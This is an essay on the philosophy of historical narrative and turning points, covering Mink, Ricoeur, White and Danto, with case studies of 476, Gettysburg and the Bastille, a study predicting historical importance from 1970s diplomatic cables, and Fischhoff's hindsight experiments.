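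Carr's reply is a good answer to Mink's claim that life has no beginnings, middles or ends. Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte had already tried to seize power in 1836 and 1840, and when he stood for president in 1848 he surely saw the election as a step in a story of his own. But the ends Carr finds in life are the ones people expect, and a history needs the one that happened. The millions who voted for Bonaparte were in the middle of stories about order, taxes or their dislike of Paris. Very few of them thought they were founding an empire, so they were not living a plot in which the election begins the Second Empire.

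Paul Ricoeur, a French philosopher, took a position between Mink's and Carr's in *Time and Narrative* (three volumes, from 1983). He distinguished three stages. Action has an order before anyone narrates it, since it involves people with aims, means, helpers and opponents, and readers must understand these things to follow any story. Plot then reshapes this order by combining aims, accidents and unintended results into a whole with an end. Finally, readers take the story back into their own lives and may act differently because of it. In one of Ricoeur's examples, a patient brings a psychoanalyst fragments of dreams and memories, and together they work out a story that the patient can accept as his own. Ricoeur thought it reasonable to say that the story was already there, untold, in the fragments.

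If Ricoeur is right, "chaos" is the wrong word in White's claim that the historian confronts "a veritable chaos of events already constituted". The record of 1851 already contains a president who wanted a second term and an assembly that stood in his way, so the historian does not have to invent the conflict. Ricoeur still thinks the plot adds a view of the conflict from its end, which the participants did not have, and on that point he is closer to Mink than to Carr. Van den Akker is willing to grant Carr and Ricoeur that time as people experience it has the beginnings of a narrative form, but he replies that this does not affect Danto's argument, which concerns dated events and their order.

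### Why two true stories do not make a longer one

Mink's other argument comes from "Narrative Form as a Cognitive Instrument" (1978), translated in a Brazilian journal as *Forma Narrativa como um Instrumento Cognitivo* (Mink, 2024). He starts with a lecture that the poet Friedrich Schiller gave in Jena in May 1789. Schiller told his students that universal history, the study of all human events as one connected story, explained how Europe had reached a stable and lasting peace. The French Revolution began less than two months later. Mink thought that nobody now believes in a single story of mankind, but that people still assume something similar, that the past is an untold story and historians uncover parts of it.

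Mink tests the assumption by asking how histories combine. Anyone can combine two chronicles by sorting their entries by date, and the result is true if both chronicles were. Mink argues that two true narratives do not fit together this way, though they should if the past were one story. For example, one history might tell how the Paris workers lost their revolution and end with Bonaparte's election in December 1848, while another might begin with that election and tell how a president became an emperor. In a book that joins them, the election falls in the middle and may well be the turning point, which it was in neither of the shorter books. Mink's own example is the Theban plays of Sophocles. If *Oedipus the King* and *Antigone* were parts of one play, they would be acts, and the first would no longer have an ending of its own.

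Mink also raises a problem about truth. A chronicle is a list of statements that p happened, then q, then r, and it is true if each statement is true. A historian who writes a narrative also implies, by how the events are arranged, that together they form a failure, a recovery or a plan that went wrong. Historians can check p, q and r, and whether p led to q, but Mink thought they had no accepted procedure for checking that larger claim. He concluded that there are no untold stories, only facts that nobody has yet put into a narrative.

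The argument about combining shows that a turning point is relative to a whole, not that it is arbitrary or unreal. France and Spain each have a geographical centre that surveyors can find, even though the two countries taken together have a different one, somewhere near the Pyrenees. The comparison fails in one respect, because historians who agree on the subject and the dates may still disagree about the turning point, whereas surveyors who agree on the borders will agree on the centre.

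The argument about truth is harder to answer. Roth (2016) states the difficulty as a dilemma in *Back to the Future*. Historians cannot write a history without some narrative structure, and philosophers have found no way to assess a narrative as a narrative. If both are true, a history is an empirical inquiry that nobody can rationally evaluate.

Van den Akker calls the central claim that a whole book supports its narrative thesis. José Carlos de la Puente Luna's *Andean Cosmopolitans* is about indigenous people from Peru who crossed the Atlantic between the 1530s and the 1690s to seek justice at the Spanish court. Its thesis is that these travellers helped to build the early modern Habsburg empire, and it puts the start of the global age in the sixteenth century. Timothy Brook's *Vermeer's Hat* places the dawn of the global world in the seventeenth. Van den Akker says that no trained historian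 would try to settle which date is right, because each phrase is shorthand for its own book's thesis. For the same reason, readers cannot detach the thesis from the book and test it separately. As Mink put it, in a remark that Roth quotes, "Where scientists can note each other's results, historians must read each other's books."

On van den Akker's account, historians can still criticise one another's books for unsound methods, misapplied concepts or inconsistency with other histories. Roth describes a bolder proposal by the Finnish philosopher Jouni-Matti Kuukkanen, who treats history as a rational practice in which hundreds of pages give reasons for a thesis. These standards can rule out bad histories, but more than one history will often meet them, as Puente Luna and Brook show. They also work better on some theses than on others. "The travellers helped to build the empire" is partly a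 causal claim, so a critic can ask how the empire would have differed if they had stayed at home, but there is much less to test in "This was the dawn of the global world".

### Does selection make a history fictional?

In the 1974 essay White called historical narratives "verbal fictions" whose contents are "as much invented as found". According to Carrard, the word "fiction" caused much of the anger that followed. It comes from a Latin verb for shaping or moulding, and on one reading White meant only that historians have to shape their material. Historians such as François Bédarida and Georg Iggers took him to mean that a history is an imaginary story with no claim to truth.

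In "Interpretation, History and Narrative" (1990), the American philosopher Noël Carroll disputes White's argument that historical narratives are fictional. As Carroll reads him, White reasons that the past does not come in the form of a story, so a historian who selects events and arranges them into one has produced something that cannot correspond to the past. Carroll objects that this sets an absurd standard for truth, because every description leaves things out. A doctor's notes omit nearly everything about the patient, and nobody calls them fictional for that reason. A narrative can be true of the past without copying it. It can follow a real course of events, in which one thing made another possible, and it can be criticized if it gets those connections wrong or omits an important one.

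In later work Carroll argued that earlier events in a narrative must, by definition, contribute causally to later ones, though they need not make them inevitable. By this test "Aristarchus anticipated Copernicus" is not a narrative, although Danto called it a narrative sentence, because Carroll regards the two discoveries as causally unrelated.

Mink had already pointed out a limit to this approach in his 1978 essay. He says that the only general test anyone has offered for whether a detail belongs in a story is causal connection with the rest, and that this test is not enough, because every event has causes and effects that are irrelevant to the story. The vote of December 1848 affected the careers of generals, the price of government bonds and the rebuilding of Paris. All of those connections may be real, but the historian still has to choose which to follow. Carroll is right that choosing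 does not make a history fictional, and any claim that an event was a turning point has to rest on the kind of connection he describes. But the causes do not determine which connections the historian follows, or whether the resulting history is a tragedy or a satire.

### Could the Holocaust be a comedy?

In 1974, White himself put a limit on historians' freedom to choose a plot. He wrote that a historian can "misfire", and he did not suppose that anyone would accept the life of President Kennedy as a comedy, though he considered romance, tragedy and satire all possible. Levisohn (2002), in *Stories about Stories about History*, points out that White never found a place for this admission in his theory.

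Levisohn also asks why a comic account of Kennedy's life fails. The assassination makes it fail only if the historian has decided to write a biography centred on Kennedy and believes that a violent death at forty-six is a misfortune. Somebody who sincerely thought an early death was a blessing might find the comic version plausible. Levisohn compares these further beliefs to gears that connect the facts to the plot. He also doubts that historians choose a plot from scratch, since they start any subject with older accounts of it, which they adjust to one another and to the evidence.

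Saul Friedländer, a historian of Nazi Germany who had survived the war as a hidden child, pressed the question at a conference in Los Angeles in 1990. If plots come from the historian, could somebody write the Holocaust as a comedy or a romance without making a historical error? White could reject outright denial of the murders, because he held that single statements of fact are true or false. It was harder for him to reject a history that got every fact right but gave the facts a grotesque plot.

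White answered in "Historical Emplotment and the Problem of Truth", published in 1992 in the conference volume *Probing the Limits of Representation*. He conceded that critics would be justified in appealing to the facts to reject a comic or pastoral plot offered as a straightforward account of the Third Reich. He made an exception for works that use an unsuitable form ironically, and praised Art Spiegelman's *Maus*, a comic book in which Jews are mice and Germans are cats.

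White then considered a real case, a 1986 account of the eastern front in the winter of 1944–45 by the German historian Andreas Hillgruber. Hillgruber asked readers to identify with the German soldiers who were protecting civilians from the Red Army. His critics objected that while the soldiers held the front, the killing of Jews continued behind it. White saw an attempt to give the army's last months the plot of a tragedy. The British historian Perry Anderson, writing in the same volume, set different limits on plot from White's. He thought the evidence rules out some plots altogether, so nobody can write the Final Solution as romance or comedy. He also thought Hillgruber was entitled to call the end of German East Prussia tragic, and that this choice of plot had not forced him into the particular judgements for which he deserved criticism.

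Part of White's response was to question storytelling itself. According to Tezcan, White held that narrative makes events easier to accept by giving them a false coherence, and that this is morally objectionable for events such as the Holocaust. He recommended techniques from modernist literature that would let historians write about such events without turning them into stories with a neat resolution. The York Historian's *Hayden White* (2017) similarly describes the essay as suggesting that some events resist a particular type of plot. The concession still stands, however, because if an event can resist a plot, then something about the event bears on which plot is right.

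### A weak thesis and a strong one

Two claims are conflated in this debate. The weak thesis is that the same facts allow several defensible plots, and the strong thesis is that nothing in the events favours one plot over another. White wrote that "we choose our past in the same way that we choose our future." He came close to the strong thesis in 1973, when he wrote that no theory can establish one mode as more realistic than the rest, and that the best grounds for choosing are "ultimately aesthetic or moral".

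Most of White's critics accept the weak thesis. Levisohn grants that several narratives often have to coexist, and Anderson allows more than one plot for the German defeat. Historians can tell the story of the Second Republic as a tragedy or as a satire and still agree on who did what on which day.

The strong thesis fails because events help determine which plots are acceptable. A defender could say that our values, rather than the facts, exclude a comic plot for Kennedy's life or the Holocaust. Values do play a part, as Levisohn's gears show. But if Kennedy had survived the shooting in Dallas, served a second term and lived to see his enemies praise him, readers with the same views about early death would accept a comic biography. Since their values are the same in both cases, the difference in acceptable plots must come from the events. Roth shares White's view that historians construct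 their narratives, but he also holds that choosing a form does not free them from the evidence.

Historians can also test a plot's turning point against evidence. Calling the June uprising the turning point of 1848 implies that later events would have gone differently without it, and research could show that this is false. But no evidence would settle whether the story should end in December 1848, with the workers beaten, or in 1875, with the vote secure.

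## Which famous turning points were made later, and which were recognised at once?

Historians can date both an event and its naming as a turning point, and the gap between the two varies widely. The gap was about a generation for the end of the western Roman Empire in 476. After the battle of Gettysburg in 1863, people disagreed within days about what had happened, and the schoolbook view of it as a turning point took hold only after the war. In July 1789, French politicians took nine days to agree on how to interpret the storming of the Bastille, and by then they were already acting on that interpretation.

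### 476: an ending that nobody announced

In 476 Odoacer, an officer of the barbarian troops serving in Italy, deposed the boy emperor Romulus Augustulus. According to StrategyPage's review of a book by the historian Marion Kruse, this happened on 4 September and hardly anyone noticed for decades. In *A.D. 476* (1983), the historian Brian Croke traced how the date became famous and found no western contemporary who commented on what the deposition meant.

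The previous twenty years help to explain the silence. After the murder of Valentinian III in March 455, nine men held the western throne in twenty-one years, and generals removed most of them. The throne had also stood empty several times, once for about seventeen months. Anyone in Rome in the autumn of 476 could reasonably have expected another emperor by the spring.

The West also still had a lawful emperor. Romulus owed his throne to his father, the general Orestes, who had driven out the emperor Julius Nepos in 475. Nepos was alive in Dalmatia, across the Adriatic, and Zeno, the emperor in Constantinople, continued to recognise him. Odoacer struck coins in his name until Nepos died in 480. The Roman senate told Zeno that one emperor was now enough for the whole empire. Croke takes this as resignation, at least for the time being. The senators were giving up a separate western emperor,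 but they had no reason to think they had left the Roman Empire.

The earliest firmly dated statement that the western empire ended in 476 comes from Marcellinus, an official from the Balkans who wrote a Latin chronicle in Constantinople in about 518. In his entry for 476, he wrote that the western empire, which Augustus had begun to rule in the 709th year after Rome's founding, perished with Augustulus, and that Gothic kings held Rome from then on. Although Marcellinus arranged his work by year, Danto's Ideal Chronicler could not have written that entry, because he records events only as they happen. The entry depends on the next four decades, in which kings ruled Italy and there was no new western emperor.

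Marcellinus was probably not the first to treat Romulus Augustulus as the last western emperor. Evagrius, a church historian of the late sixth century, wrote that this Romulus was the last emperor of Rome, 1,303 years after the reign of the first Romulus. Scholars usually trace the remark to a lost work by Eustathius of Epiphaneia, who wrote in the east soon after 500.

It matters who first said that the western empire ended in 476, because the writer's position suggests the purpose of the claim. In 1967 the historian Marinus Wes argued that it came from a lost history by the Roman senator Symmachus, who looked back bitterly on the empire while living under Gothic rule. Many scholars accepted this, including Arnaldo Momigliano, whose 1973 essay gave the event its best-known description, a fall without noise. Croke replied that the chronicler Marcellinus saw the west as the court in Constantinople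 saw it. Marcellinus left out the emperor Avitus, whom the eastern court never recognised, and called the emperor Severus a usurper. Croke adds that a Roman senator would more naturally have picked 480, when the last emperor whom the senate acknowledged died.

Croke makes a strong case against Wes, but his own account rests partly on the silence of western writers, few of whose works survive. He concedes that it would be rash to assume nobody in Italy ever made the same remark. If he is right about the surviving texts, the first writers to date the western empire's end to 476 lived in the east, which still had an emperor, and were looking back at what the west had become. Their idea later became useful when Justinian, whom Marcellinus had served, sent armies to Italy in the 530s, because Justinian could claim to be restoring imperial rule there only if it had lapsed.

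For a long time 476 was one candidate among several.

| Year | What happened | Who singled it out |
|---|---|---|
| 454 | Valentinian III killed Aetius, his strongest general | Marcellinus, in the same chronicle |
| 465 | Severus died, and the general Ricimer held power without an emperor | Theophanes, a ninth-century Byzantine chronicler |
| 476 | Odoacer deposed Romulus | Marcellinus, and probably Eustathius before him |
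| 480 | Nepos died in Dalmatia | Procopius, who counted Odoacer's rule in Italy from then |

Marcellinus dated the fall of the western realm to both 454 and 476. He wrote under 454 that it fell with Aetius and had not recovered since, and the inconsistency does not seem to have bothered him. The last ruler, deposed in 476, shared his names with Romulus, who had founded the city, and Augustus, who had founded the empire. Theophanes pointed out the repeated Romulus. Such a coincidence is useful for emplotment and probably helped the date of 476 survive, though nobody can show that it did.

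Jordanes, a Goth who wrote in Constantinople in 551, repeated the date. Paul the Deacon passed it on to the medieval chroniclers of western Europe, and the Renaissance historian Flavio Biondo stressed it. Eighteenth-century professors at Göttingen, above all Johann Christoph Gatterer, gave it the authority that put it into modern textbooks. Anniversaries also helped to establish it. For the fifteen-hundredth, in September 1976, scholars from seven countries met to discuss the social revolution that, in their scheme, led from slavery to feudalism. Irmscher (2021), in *La fine dell'impero romano d'occidente nella letteratura bizantina*, complains that they paid no attention to the actual events of 476.

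The historian Peter Heather, in *Roms Untergang*, a chapter from the German edition of his book on Rome's fall, treats 476 as the collapse of the western empire and contrasts it with the eastern empire, which flourished for another century and conquered the Vandals and Ostrogoths. He is surely right that the west lost something real in 476. No separate western emperor reigned again until the pope crowned Charlemagne in 800. But Heather also shows how much the date of an ending depends on what the historian counts. Edward Gibbon let the Roman Empire last in the east until the Ottomans took Constantinople in 1453, while Heather puts the decisive break there in the seventh century, with the rise of Islam.

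The claim that the deposition of 476 changed what followed is weak. If Odoacer had put another boy on the throne, he would probably have governed through him, as Ricimer had done with earlier emperors, and Italy would have had much the same army, landowners and senate. The deposition is important mainly as the last in a series, and nobody could recognise it as the last until enough time had passed without another.

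### Gettysburg: a verdict that people disputed from the start

From 1 to 3 July 1863, Robert E. Lee's Confederate army attacked a Union army at Gettysburg, Pennsylvania, failed to dislodge it, and then went back to Virginia. On 4 July the Confederate fortress of Vicksburg, on the Mississippi, surrendered to Ulysses Grant.

People disagreed about Gettysburg's importance as soon as they heard the news. *Was Gettysburg the Turning Point of the War?* (Civil War Memory, 2005) collects several reactions from people who saw a great change. George Templeton Strong, a New York diarist, wrote that "the charm of Robert Lee's invincibility is broken". Henry Adams, in London, where his father was the American minister, concluded from the Union victories at Gettysburg and Vicksburg that foreign intervention was no longer a possibility. John B. Jones, a clerk in the Confederate War Department in Richmond,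 called it the darkest day of the war.

Lee described Gettysburg differently to different people. In a private letter of 12 July 1863, printed in History of War's *Recollections and Letters of General Robert E. Lee*, he admitted that his success was "not so great as reported" and that his army had failed to drive the enemy from its position. But according to The Washington Times (2004), he told the brother of the Confederate secretary of war a few days after the battle that "we did whip" the Union army and that it would now keep quiet for six months. The newspaper adds that during the war Lee avoided any remark that might weaken his army. His forecast was more accurate than his claim of victory, since the two armies did not fight another major battle in Virginia until May 1864.

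Many Confederates were closer to Lee's public view than to Jones's. *Lee's Army Has Not Lost Any of Its Prestige* (Gallagher 2013), an essay first published in the 1990s, draws on letters, diaries and newspapers from the army and the home front. It argues that many of the people who wrote them saw Gettysburg as a costly setback rather than a catastrophe, kept their faith in Lee, and took the loss of Vicksburg much harder. This evidence shows what people believed, and they had reasons to believe it. Lee had left the field on his own initiative a day after the fighting ended, and the Union army had not destroyed his army on its way home.

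The blog Cosmic America (2012) lists what nobody could have known that summer: Gettysburg was the biggest battle of the war, it ended Lee's last invasion of the North, and Abraham Lincoln would use the battlefield to redefine what the war was for in his November address. The first two are narrative sentences in Danto's sense, because "biggest" and "last" compare the battle with everything up to 1865. Even Strong, who was right about Lee's reputation, could not have written them that summer.

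Strong and Jones thought Gettysburg decisive during the war, however, so the blog goes too far in saying that it became decisive only afterwards. After the war, the story took a settled form and people had new reasons to tell it. Former Confederates writing in the Lost Cause tradition held that the South had fought nobly against impossible odds. After Lee died in 1870, officers such as Jubal Early blamed the defeat on James Longstreet, the general who had commanded the main attacks on the second and third days. The accusation was strongest if Gettysburg had decided the war, because then Longstreet's slowness, and not Lee, had cost the South its independence. The claim also suited Northerners because it honoured the men who had held the line. In 1892 they dedicated a monument on the battlefield to the "High Water Mark of the Rebellion".

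The battle's importance also depends on what Lee was trying to do. *The Army of Northern Virginia and the Gettysburg Campaign* (Hartwig 2010) reviews a century of disagreement about this. Some historians think Lee marched north mainly for food and supplies. Clifford Dowdey, for example, called the campaign the largest commissary raid in modern warfare. If they are right, the campaign succeeded despite the defeat, because Lee's army came home with a large quantity of supplies. Others think he wanted a victory that would strengthen the Northern peace movement and perhaps end the war, in which case the defeat was very serious. Hartwig observes that the first reading is also kinder to Lee's reputation.

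In his official reports, Lee wrote that he had meant to draw the Union army out of Virginia, upset its plans for the summer and strike it if he got the chance. He added that military success might bring "other valuable results", which Hartwig takes to mean political ones. Getting supplies was not one of the aims in that plan. Lee also had a precedent in his 1862 invasion of Maryland, which ended in disappointment at Antietam but disrupted the Union war effort, and Lincoln's party lost ground in the elections that autumn.

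Gettysburg could have mattered a great deal whatever people thought of it in July 1863. Lee lost roughly a third of his army and never led another invasion of the North. The losses did not cripple him at once, since in September he could still send part of his army to Georgia, where it helped win the battle of Chickamauga. The stronger argument for the battle's importance is that a Confederate victory in Pennsylvania, in the same week that Vicksburg fell, might have given the Northern peace movement what it needed. By that argument, Gettysburg was important mainly for what it prevented, even if most of the war continued much as before.

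Adams's remark about foreign intervention shows how hard such comparisons are. He was right about the outcome, since no foreign power intervened, but he was reacting to Gettysburg and Vicksburg together. Hartwig also quotes Sir Frederick Maurice, a British soldier who wrote about Lee in the 1920s, as arguing that Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation had already made British intervention impossible. If Maurice was right, the danger had ended about six months before Adams thought it did.

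### The Bastille: a name within nine days

In June 1789 the commoners' delegates to the French Estates General, an assembly that had not met for 175 years, declared themselves the National Assembly and claimed to speak for the nation. On 11 July Louis XVI dismissed his popular minister Jacques Necker and began to surround Paris and Versailles with troops. He seemed ready to dissolve the Assembly by force. On the morning of 14 July a crowd in Paris took thirty to forty thousand muskets from the Invalides, then crossed the city to the Bastille, an old fortress and prison, for gunpowder. Nearly a hundred attackers died before the garrison lowered the drawbridge. The crowd found seven prisoners inside. It later killed the commander and paraded his head on a pike.

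In *Logics of History* (2005, reprinting a 1996 article), the historian William Sewell reconstructs how the meaning of these acts changed from day to day. When the report reached the Assembly at Versailles that evening, the clerk recorded "disastrous news" and a mournful silence. Educated people thought of crowd violence as something like a natural disaster. The next morning the marquis de Sillery warned that the killings had roused the people to a fury that would be hard to stop, and suggested that the king's ministers had provoked it to justify repression. Most deputies feared that the crowd had helped the king.

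By 16 July the king had ordered his troops away and recalled Necker. A delegation from the Assembly had visited Paris and met weeping, cheering crowds instead of a mob. Jean-Joseph Mounier, who reported on the visit, still regretted the violence but now said that Paris had earned its liberty by its courage. On 17 July the king came to Paris, where the new mayor told him that the people had reconquered their king, and the king put the rebels' rosette on his hat.

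The deputies still had no settled name for the events of 14 July. They needed one on 20 July, when the conservative Lally-Tolendal proposed a motion condemning political violence in general, after a crowd near Paris had killed a miller it accused of hoarding grain. Other deputies saw the motion as an attack on the men of 14 July. Maximilien Robespierre asked what could be more legitimate than rising against a conspiracy to destroy the nation. De Blesau, an obscure deputy from Brittany, warned against confusing riots with "legitimate and necessary revolutions". François Buzot said that the Parisians had won the Assembly its freedom, and that citizens might have to take up arms again. Three days later, after a crowd had murdered two more officials, deputies condemned the new killings by contrasting them with the violence of 14 July. Even the conservative Pierre-Victor Malouet now called 14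 July "a national insurrection against despotism".

Sewell argues that these men were inventing a category. Before that summer, "revolution" meant any great change in the affairs of a state, so the word would have fitted both the king's attempted coup and the rising against it. By 23 July it could mean a rising in which the people use justified violence to impose a new political order. The deputies reached this meaning by joining two ideas that they had kept apart, though the French phrase *le peuple* covered both. They had spoken of the sovereign people as rational and majestic, and of the actual people in the streets as dangerous.

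The Bastille's reputation helped make its capture the turning point. Jacques Godechot, who wrote the standard account of the day, thought the capture of the Invalides was militarily more important, because it showed that the royal troops would not resist the Parisians. But nobody had died at the Invalides, and it had no dark legend. Writers had for decades described the Bastille as a place where despots buried innocent men alive.

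### What a name can change

The dates partly settle whether the naming changed the course of events or only described a change that had already happened. The new meaning of "revolution" cannot explain the king's retreat, because he had withdrawn his troops, recalled Necker and humbled himself in Paris by 17 July, before the debates of 20 and 23 July. Sewell agrees that events partly produced the concept, and says it would never have emerged if the attack had not led to a victory over the king.

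The naming could still affect what came afterwards. Sewell considers a simpler explanation, that the Assembly was making a sensible alliance with the winning side. That explains why the deputies stopped condemning the Parisians, but not why they went on to declare that a popular rising had an authority above the law. The declaration was against their own interest, since they claimed to be the only legitimate voice of the nation and it implied that any future crowd might speak for the nation too. In August 1792 Parisian insurgents stormed the Tuileries palace, and the monarchy fell. It would be hard to prove that they would have stayed at home if Lally-Tolendal's motion had passed in 1789, and Sewell does not try. But the deputies had made such a rising easier to justify, which changed what people were able to do next. The historian Lynn Hunt makes the wider claim that people's subjective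 views of the French Revolution "had everything to do with how events developed".

The deputies of 1789 had the authority to settle some of the consequences of the event they were naming, because those consequences were still open. The economists who date recessions have no such power, because they announce a peak too late to move it. Sewell holds that a new meaning lasts only if an institution with enough power endorses it. That condition explains why so many announcements of a new era come to nothing. A newspaper writer in Paris had already described the attackers of the Bastille as citizens and soldiers of the nation, but his description became binding only when the Assembly adopted it and the king gave way.

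Gettysburg suggests that refusing to call an event decisive can also have effects. If Gallagher is right, many Confederates did not think they had suffered a decisive defeat, and so went on supporting Lee and his army. This may be one reason the war lasted another twenty-one months. Had they all agreed with Jones that this was the darkest day, desertion and despair might have made Gettysburg as decisive as the Lost Cause writers later said it was. This is speculation, but it means contemporaries' opinions are part of the evidence about an event's effects, and historians cannot treat them simply as good or bad guesses.

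Sewell defines a historical event as a branching sequence of occurrences that contemporaries recognise as notable and that durably transforms structures, by which he means the lasting arrangements of ideas, resources and power in a society. The definition suits 1789 but is too narrow for turning points in general. It excludes the deposition of Romulus in 476, which few people at the time found notable, and any change that went unnoticed, however much it altered. Contemporary recognition is one way an event comes to matter, but disease, debt and the loss of a province can change a society without it.

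Turning points are therefore not always made in hindsight. The deputies gave 14 July a significance it had lacked that evening, and they did so while they could still act on it. But nobody in July 1789 could know whether the new course would last, and Sewell's own definition requires a durable transformation. He also admits that historians must set an event's boundaries afterwards. He ends the taking of the Bastille on 23 July because he is studying the idea of revolution, and he says that somebody studying the new citizen militia might well choose other dates.

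The deputies were also poor judges of where events were leading. In the speech of 16 July that began to turn the Assembly's opinion, Mounier promised that the troubles would cease and a constitution would follow. He said the citizens of Paris would put up a statue on the ruins of the Bastille to the good king who had restored their liberty, but three and a half years later they watched the king's execution.

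## How well can people at the time tell what will prove important?

To measure how often people correctly judge the importance of events in their own time, we need a large set of events, most of them trivial, with one judgement of each from the time and another from decades later. Famous cases such as Gettysburg and the Bastille are not enough, because we remember them for how they turned out. *Predicting History* (2019), by Risi, Sharma and colleagues, came close to meeting these requirements using diplomatic cables.

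### Two million cables

The researchers collected 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department and its embassies exchanged between 1973 and 1979. Most dealt with routine business, such as officials' travel plans and embassy parties. Decades later, historians chose 1,723 of the cables, fewer than one in a thousand, for *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the department's official published record. The researchers treated a cable's inclusion as a later judgment that it was important.

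To score how important each cable seemed at the time, two historians of the period read hundreds of them and identified 22 markings that reflected the sender's view. A secret classification raised a cable's score, as did the word "Cherokee", which meant that the cable needed the attention of the president or the secretary of state. A tag for administrative business lowered it. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned the most important events of the period, including the Iranian Revolution and the Vietnamese invasion of Cambodia.

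Picking out important cables can go wrong in two ways, so the researchers needed a measure that penalises both. Precision is the share of flagged cables that the historians chose, and recall is the share of chosen cables that the method flagged. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. Someone who flagged all two million cables would have perfect recall but almost no precision, and an F1 of about 0.002.

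The contemporaries' score reached an F1 of 0.86 at best on a balanced sample, with one unchosen cable for each chosen one. The F1 fell to 0.33 with fifty unchosen cables for each chosen one, to 0.24 with a hundred, and to 0.05 on the full set.

Much of this fall comes from the rarity of important cables in the full set. Suppose diplomats flag 80 of every 100 important cables and one of every 100 unimportant ones. In a balanced sample, they flag one unimportant cable for every 80 important ones. In the full set, where unimportant cables outnumber important ones by 1,132 to one, they flag 1,132 unimportant cables for every 80 important ones, and F1 drops to 0.12, although their judgment is just as good. Risi and colleagues are still right to emphasise the full set, because trivial events vastly outnumber important ones in life too.

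In the full set, the highest-scoring cables were four percentage points more likely to enter the published record than the lowest-scoring ones. That gap is more than forty times the average cable's chance of about 0.09 percent. The diplomats could not reliably pick the individual cables that historians would want, but they did far better than guessing. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein judged the result less favorably in Bloomberg News' *We're living in historic times. Or are we?* (2019), concluding that the diplomats did better than random, "but not a lot better".

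### A chronicler that learns from historians

Danto's Ideal Chronicler knows everything that happens as it happens, which no diplomat does. To approximate such an observer, Risi and colleagues trained a computer model they called the simulated ideal chronicler. It combined many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before, and used thousands of features of each cable, including its markings, its subject tags and its text, which another program had sorted into 500 topics. They trained it on the cables of 1973 to 1978, with the historians' choices attached, and then had it predict which of the roughly 322,000 cables from 1979 were among the 168 the historians had chosen.

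| Method | Cables flagged | Hits | False alarms | Chosen cables missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contemporaries' score | 770 | 17 | 753 | 151 |
| Simulated chronicler | 200 | 27 | 173 | 141 |

The historians had chosen about 2 percent of the cables that the contemporaries' score flagged and 13.5 percent of those the model flagged. The model's F1 was 0.14, four times that of the contemporaries' score for the same year.

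The two methods mostly found different cables, with only three hits in common. The score was high for secret and urgent messages about contacts with foreign leaders, but many of these messages never entered the record. The model relied more on subject matter. It placed a cable from Baghdad titled "Passing the Torch: Saddam Is Solidly In Charge" in the top 0.03 percent, although its sender had not marked it urgent or restricted.

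The model may have done better than its scores in the table. The researchers read all 200 cables it flagged and found that 83 of the 173 false alarms concerned the same subjects as the hits. A long negotiation could produce dozens of cables, and the historians might print one. Counting those 83 as correct raises precision to 55 percent and F1 to 0.24. The model still missed 141 of the 168 cables the historians chose.

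One cable that the historians chose came from a review of the department's policy against hiring gay people. The model scored it lower than almost every other cable they chose. The cable was unclassified and administrative, and the published volumes for those years gave the model no similar examples to learn from. Scholars now see it as part of an important moment in the history of gay rights. The historian Lucian Hölscher doubted that historians often find important events that people at the time overlooked, though this cable seems to be an example.

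### Was Danto right?

Risi and colleagues conclude that Danto was "substantively correct", because even their best model did poorly once trivial cables vastly outnumbered important ones. They add that their results contradict the claim that historical importance cannot be predicted at all. Sunstein's verdict on Danto was "Not quite, but pretty close".

Their test measures forecasting, but Danto's argument was about descriptions, so his point would hold even if a diplomat had guessed all 168 cables correctly. A low score does not prove him right either, because it may have causes other than an unknown future.

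One possible cause is that selection for a record is an imperfect measure of significance. *Foreign Relations* covers diplomacy, so a cable that mattered greatly to the history of medicine might be left out. The historians did not read all two million cables, and if they used secrecy markings to find the interesting ones, contemporaries would seem to have judged importance better than they did. Cables also don't match events one to one, since a treaty takes months and generates many messages, and a single message may cover several events.

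The score is also an odd measure of what diplomats expected. Marking a cable for instant delivery means that somebody must act on it tonight, and an extremely urgent cable can be forgotten within a week. The researchers, not the diplomats, determined how many cables were flagged, by choosing the cut-off that gave the highest F1. A stricter cut-off would have produced fewer false alarms and fewer hits. Connelly told Scientific American that he thinks there is "a kind of narcissism of the present". He may be right, but the 753 false alarms are weak evidence for it, because the senders had not called those cables historic.

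The simulated chronicler learned from choices that historians made decades later, an advantage nobody had in 1979. But it only sorted words into topics and could not follow an argument, so a well-informed observer at the time might have done better or worse. A modern language model would read the cables much better, but it would also have read histories of the Iranian Revolution, so its predictions would be weak evidence of what people could have foreseen.

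The evidence is strongest on what kinds of event people recognise as important. Diplomats in the 1970s knew that a revolution in Iran was important, but they had trouble with small beginnings, as the hiring cable shows. Imprecise forecasts can also help. Risi and colleagues estimate that a model tuned for recall might find more than 80 percent of the chosen cables, but would also raise many more false alarms. That would be useful to an archivist deciding what to read first, but not to someone who wants to know which event today is the turning point.

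### Why past turns look as if people should have seen them

The past often looks predictable even though people at the time missed so much, partly because the published record is selective. Someone who opens it finds urgent cables about Iran and may conclude that the diplomats knew what was coming, without seeing the hundreds of equally urgent cables that led nowhere. Another reason is outcome knowledge, which means knowing how things turned out while judging what came before. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff identified its role through experiments in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975).

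In the first experiment, Israeli students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One passage described the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The others covered a near-riot in Atlanta and two patients in psychotherapy. One group of students read only the passage. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence, which for each group reported a different outcome as the actual one, so three of these groups received a false ending.

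In Fischhoff's experiment, students who read no ending gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8 percent, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2 percent. The average probability given to a Gurkha victory rose from 21.3 to 38.4 percent among students who read that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, and in all 24 such comparisons the reported outcome seemed more likely to those who had read it. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points. Only about 2 percent of the students who had read an ending gave it a probability of 100 percent, so few saw it as inevitable.

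The endings also changed which facts the students thought important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In one set of students, those who had read that the British won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who had read that the Gurkhas won rated it at 4.11. Hayden White described historians as choosing events to fit a story, and these students did something similar with a passage of twelve facts, apparently without noticing.

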